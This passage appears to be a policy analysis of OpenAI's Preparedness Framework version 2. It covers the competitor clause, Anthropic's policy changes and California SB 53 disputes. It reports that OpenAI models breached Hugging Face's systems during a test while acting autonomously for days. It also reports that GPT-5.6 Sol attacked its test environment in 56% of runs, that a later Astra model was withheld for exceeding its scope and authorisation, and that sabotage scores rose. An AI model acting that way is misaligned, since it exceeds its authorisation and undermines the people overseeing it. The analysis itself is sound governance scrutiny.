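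If OpenAI judged the risk it added as a proportion of the existing risk, the clause would allow it to add more as rivals became more dangerous. If the rival had raised the yearly risk to 10%, the same 0.2 percentage points would be an increase of only one-fiftieth. A fixed limit on added risk would avoid this.

Small increases also accumulate. If OpenAI and four other companies each added 0.2 percentage points in turn, the yearly risk would climb from 2% to 3%, although no company had raised it by more than a tenth. The last company's increase would look smaller than the first's, about 7% compared with 10%, because the others had already raised the baseline.

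Nobody can estimate such risks to a tenth of a percentage point, and version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to try. The company would have to judge a difference in risk much smaller than its uncertainty about the total risk, and do so under commercial pressure.

### Whether the conditions prevent a race to the bottom

OpenAI's defence is the third condition, which it included "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition prevents OpenAI from matching or undercutting the rival it cites, but it still allows a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, three companies scored 90, and a fourth released a dangerous model with a score of 20. If all three had a clause like OpenAI's, each could fall to 21 and still be more protective than the fourth. If the fourth then fell to 10, they could fall to 11. Only the first condition might stop them, and whether it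 would depends on what "meaningfully" means.

Real safeguards are also harder to rank than scores. One company may have better monitoring while another has a model that refuses more reliably. Mowshowitz worried that two laboratories could each call the other reckless. He suggested that a company should be able to relax its requirements only if its model was no more capable than the rival's and its safeguards clearly included all of the rival's and more, in the judgment of a trusted third party.

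Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the clause could create good incentives if companies agreed on what counted as dangerous. A company that releases a dangerous model gains less from going first if its competitors can follow, and OpenAI's acknowledgement would draw attention to that company's irresponsibility. The incentive is weaker for a company that is behind and has no lead to lose. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to go further by naming the company and explaining what it had done. He also thought OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions even if Meta, xAI or DeepSeek behaved recklessly.

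Other critics were harsher. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the line about competitors was a sign of a coming race to the bottom, and that nothing such companies say about safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Goldman and Kahn quoted him when discussing the clause, but his quoted words are about companies racing to build AI that replaces humans and don't mention the clause.

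Marcus is right that OpenAI's commitment is conditional. But OpenAI could already rewrite the whole framework whenever it wanted, and the clause at least commits it to acknowledging publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor released without comparable ones. That benefit is smaller if OpenAI can relax them through section 4.2 instead.

### Fortune's account of "critical risk"

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical systems, but this summary omits most of its requirements. The rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet all three conditions.

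Version 2 classifies models by capability, and OpenAI can release a model with Critical capability whenever its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, whatever its competitors have done. The summary also wrongly implies that a competitor must release such a model first.

Under version 2, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It is unclear whether the competitor clause could override this rule. The halt appears among the safeguard guidelines, so OpenAI could argue that it is one of the requirements the clause allows the company to adjust. On that reading, if a rival released a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could continue developing a Critical model before working out which safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI should rule this out explicitly.

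### Anthropic's exception and its change of policy

Anthropic had a similar provision six months before OpenAI did, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

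| | Anthropic, October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A rival has passed a threshold or will do so imminently | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did |
| Limit on added risk | None specified, but Anthropic expects its share to be small | No meaningful increase in overall risk |
| Safeguards compared with the rival's | No requirement | More protective |
| Public statement | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own | Acknowledge the adjustment |
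| Further duty | Invest significantly in making the case for US regulation | Share information to validate the comparison |

OpenAI's version puts tighter limits on how far the company can relax its safeguards. Anthropic's has the advantage of requiring the company to seek regulation, which could address the rival's behaviour itself.

Apart from this exception, Anthropic had promised to restrict deployment and pause training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem, because the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and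 the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had definitely passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

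Under its new policy, Anthropic routinely considers marginal risk in its decisions. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument that its contribution is small plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must both approve. OpenAI's chief executive can use the competitor clause without the board's prior approval, though the board can reverse the decision.

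Anthropic has also reversed its default. In 2024 it promised strict safeguards unless a competitor behaved recklessly. Now, only when it has a clear lead does it promise to delay development if necessary to meet its strictest standard. When all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, it promises to match them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

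Anthropic's experience also provides an argument for having some exception. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but a company that can lower its safeguards openly has less reason to understate what its models can do. Gallagher concluded instead that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that companies need common standards they don't write themselves.

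### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly invoked the clause as of early December 2026. Gallagher's article, which covers events up to March 2026, includes no such case. When OpenAI first rated a model Critical, it reported tightening its safeguards rather than relaxing them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, states that the model's cybersecurity capability required stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking.

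The clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it. But a rival's model could have influenced a decision under section 4.2 without any announcement.

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no competitor clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI would still have to meet this condition if it relaxed its safeguards under section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it lists "market analyses" among the information it may use to assess risk, so competitors' models could affect that assessment too.

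In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed a more cooperative response to competitive pressure. It called for "collective action among frontier labs" and government measures to change incentives and help companies coordinate, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. OpenAI promised concrete proposals soon. If companies could agree on common safeguards and check that others kept to them, OpenAI would have less reason to lower its own safeguards.

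## Two disputes over whether OpenAI followed version 2

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, made breaking a published safety framework a legal matter. Each developer still chooses its own rules, but it may not mislead the public about whether it follows them, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. In 2026, the Midas Project repeatedly accused OpenAI of breaking this law, and OpenAI denied doing so.

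### How much version 2 guarantees

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, released in the month that California enacted the law, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed how firmly version 2 commits OpenAI to anything. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object allows or pushes people to do, and treated the policy document as the object. In their scheme, a passage can allow, encourage, discourage or request an action or, most strongly, demand or refuse it. They classified passages about OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared version 2 with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 groups.

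They concluded that version 2 requests evaluations in only three of the 24 groups and requires none. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities, because OpenAI removed that level from the framework, and that it allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models. The last finding is the most important. The leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI wrote that the advisory group cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision but is not required to.

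The other findings are weaker. Many of the 24 groups, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, mostly fall outside the severe harms the framework covers. OpenAI could already release medium-rated models under version 1. Coggins and colleagues argue that version 2 requires nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of any written policy, so it can't show that version 2 is weaker than any other framework. They also object that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee, but they cite an announcement from 2024, and Altman left the committee that September.

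The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one framework and three sets of decision-makers, and did not systematically examine related regulations. SB 53 is relevant because it lets California's attorney general act when a company ignores its own framework.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI applied as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the model had passed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

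The dispute is about the safeguards against misalignment that come with a High rating in cybersecurity, and it depends on three passages in version 2.

| Part of version 2 | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its handling of every other risk |
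| Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |

Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions without a human directing it, enough for something like a major cyberattack.

According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated both its framework and SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests or in the judgment of internal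 experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous and that OpenAI was trying not to admit it had neither followed its plan nor updated it. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler also found the wording clear.

The text supports OpenAI's position more than these critics acknowledged. Version 2 describes the safeguards as specific to the risks listed beside them, and the only listed risk of a model escaping OpenAI's control includes the condition about autonomy. The entry on Long-range Autonomy would also add little for cybersecurity if every High model already needed the same safeguards.

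The critics' reading is still better. The requirement has no such condition, and OpenAI could easily have added one, since it did limit the requirement to large-scale internal deployment. More importantly, OpenAI lists showing that a model can't act autonomously as one way to meet the requirement. That would make little sense if the requirement never applied to models that lack autonomy.

The two readings differ in what OpenAI has to prove. In a Safeguards Report, it must decide how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. On its own reading, OpenAI only had to find no long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no definitive test for that. It was therefore more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy, since it assumed High capability in cybersecurity when it couldn't rule it out.

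The evidence on autonomy was mixed. According to the system card, the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security laboratory, separately tested it on multi-stage operations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave the model a sabotage score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. However, Apollo's sabotage tasks were short, and it had told the model to carry them out. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception.

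Neither side gives much weight to the words "large-scale internal deployment" in its published argument. Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex to customers would not by itself trigger the requirement, so the Midas Project's case depends on how widely OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI did not dispute that point in its reply to Nolan.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, which is a fair criticism even if OpenAI's reading is right. OpenAI left the framework unchanged and explained its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. Comparing copies of the framework, as the Watchtower does for changed policies, would not have revealed that OpenAI had narrowed how it applied the rule.

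A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any action over the release since then.

### The argument returns after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued that this was plainly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

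The breach doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier, but OpenAI could no longer rely on its newer models lacking autonomy. OpenAI later wrote that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every training or test run in which models used tools. Version 2 ties misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so it doesn't clearly require them for such tests. The breach therefore exposed a gap in the framework, whether or not OpenAI also violated it.

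Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Johnston thought the breach fit a plain reading of this definition, but conceded that the flaws involved might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but promised a technical report after a review. It later said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. Its posts about Astra, its next major model, do not explain how it rated the unreleased model involved in the breach.

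### Astra and the duty to halt development

Within weeks, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical. Astra had played no part in the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| After the July breach | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra and pauses some work on it |
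| 18 August | OpenAI promises to revise the Preparedness Framework, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 14 September | Fortune reports the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk ratings |
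| Late September | OpenAI withholds a later Astra model |

Astra was the first test of version 2's rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

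Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. In a later post on AI policy, OpenAI promised to "slow or stop" unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework". But version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models and doesn't offer slowing down as an alternative.

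OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, on 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. This is the weaker defence, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the same sort of evidence. Second, the required halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which takes less time than putting them in place. In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI listed new controls that included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent. If those controls met a Critical standard, the halt may have lasted only hours.

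Outsiders can't check whether they did. Version 2 refers to appendices that illustrate suitable safeguards and security controls for High models, but it refers to no standard for Critical models, presumably because OpenAI expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". OpenAI hadn't done so when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework. This broke no rule, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to make the update, not promised to. But as a result, OpenAI decided what a Critical standard was, applied it to Astra and judged the result within four weeks, without publishing the standard in its framework.

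OpenAI published some evidence for its judgment. In a test of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI ran these tests itself, and other safeguards would have to catch the roughly one in twelve hacking requests that Astra didn't refuse.

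The precautions also had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and had warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of these precautions were a response to the Hugging Face breach, so version 2 doesn't fully explain them. Still, OpenAI accepted these drawbacks and delayed training and release, which counts against the view that its safety commitments had no practical effect.

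OpenAI also withheld a later Astra model at the end of September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The decision shows that OpenAI would cancel a release over a model's behaviour, but it isn't clear whether version 2 required this, because the framework sets no measurable bar for staying within authorisation.

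### The complaint about missing risk ratings

The Midas Project's September complaint concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI named in May 2026 as the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The document describes risk tiers from 1 to 3. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

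OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It pointed to its system cards and repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

This reply is fairly convincing for cyber offence. Tier 3 has almost the same definition as Critical in version 2, so readers who knew that Astra was Critical could work out its tier. The Frontier Governance Framework also commits OpenAI to publishing "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but does not specifically promise to publish the tier. For manipulation, OpenAI had written that its approach was still exploratory.

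The complaint is stronger on loss of control, which has no single equivalent among version 2's Tracked Categories. A model in Tier 2 for loss of control performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. Readers can't tell from a Critical rating in cybersecurity whether Astra belongs in that tier. OpenAI can defend not assigning a tier because it called most of these tiers exploratory and promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But it also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, so it should have had results to report. Its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions are relevant to this risk, but they don't provide an overall rating.

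If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher had already argued that fines of this size would do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. A finding that OpenAI had broken the law might damage its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances.

### The promised revision and the law on edits

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This would go further than version 2, which requires safeguards during development mainly for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework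 to codify these practices. On 18 November, it published another account of its safeguards in a post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, but no revised Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI repeats this deadline in its Frontier Governance Framework and promises to list the changes and its reasons in a change log. If the rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to justify any material reduction in its duties. Describing the change as "more detail" would probably not have been enough to justify the narrower commitment to test fine-tuned models.

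Under the rule, OpenAI can publish its reasons after a change has taken effect, and it makes the first judgment about which changes are material. The law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it explains why. The rule also doesn't cover usage policies, so it would not have required OpenAI to explain why it removed the ban on military uses.

SB 53 may not fully cover the Preparedness Framework either. In its first complaint, in February, the Midas Project treated version 2 as legally binding. Since May, OpenAI has had a separate document for SB 53, so it could argue that breaking or rewriting the Preparedness Framework has no consequences under that law. Gallagher criticised Anthropic for similarly putting detailed voluntary commitments in one document and vaguer legal ones in another. However, OpenAI wrote that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one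 refers readers to version 2 for details of who approves a release. The attorney general could argue that at least those parts of version 2 are binding.
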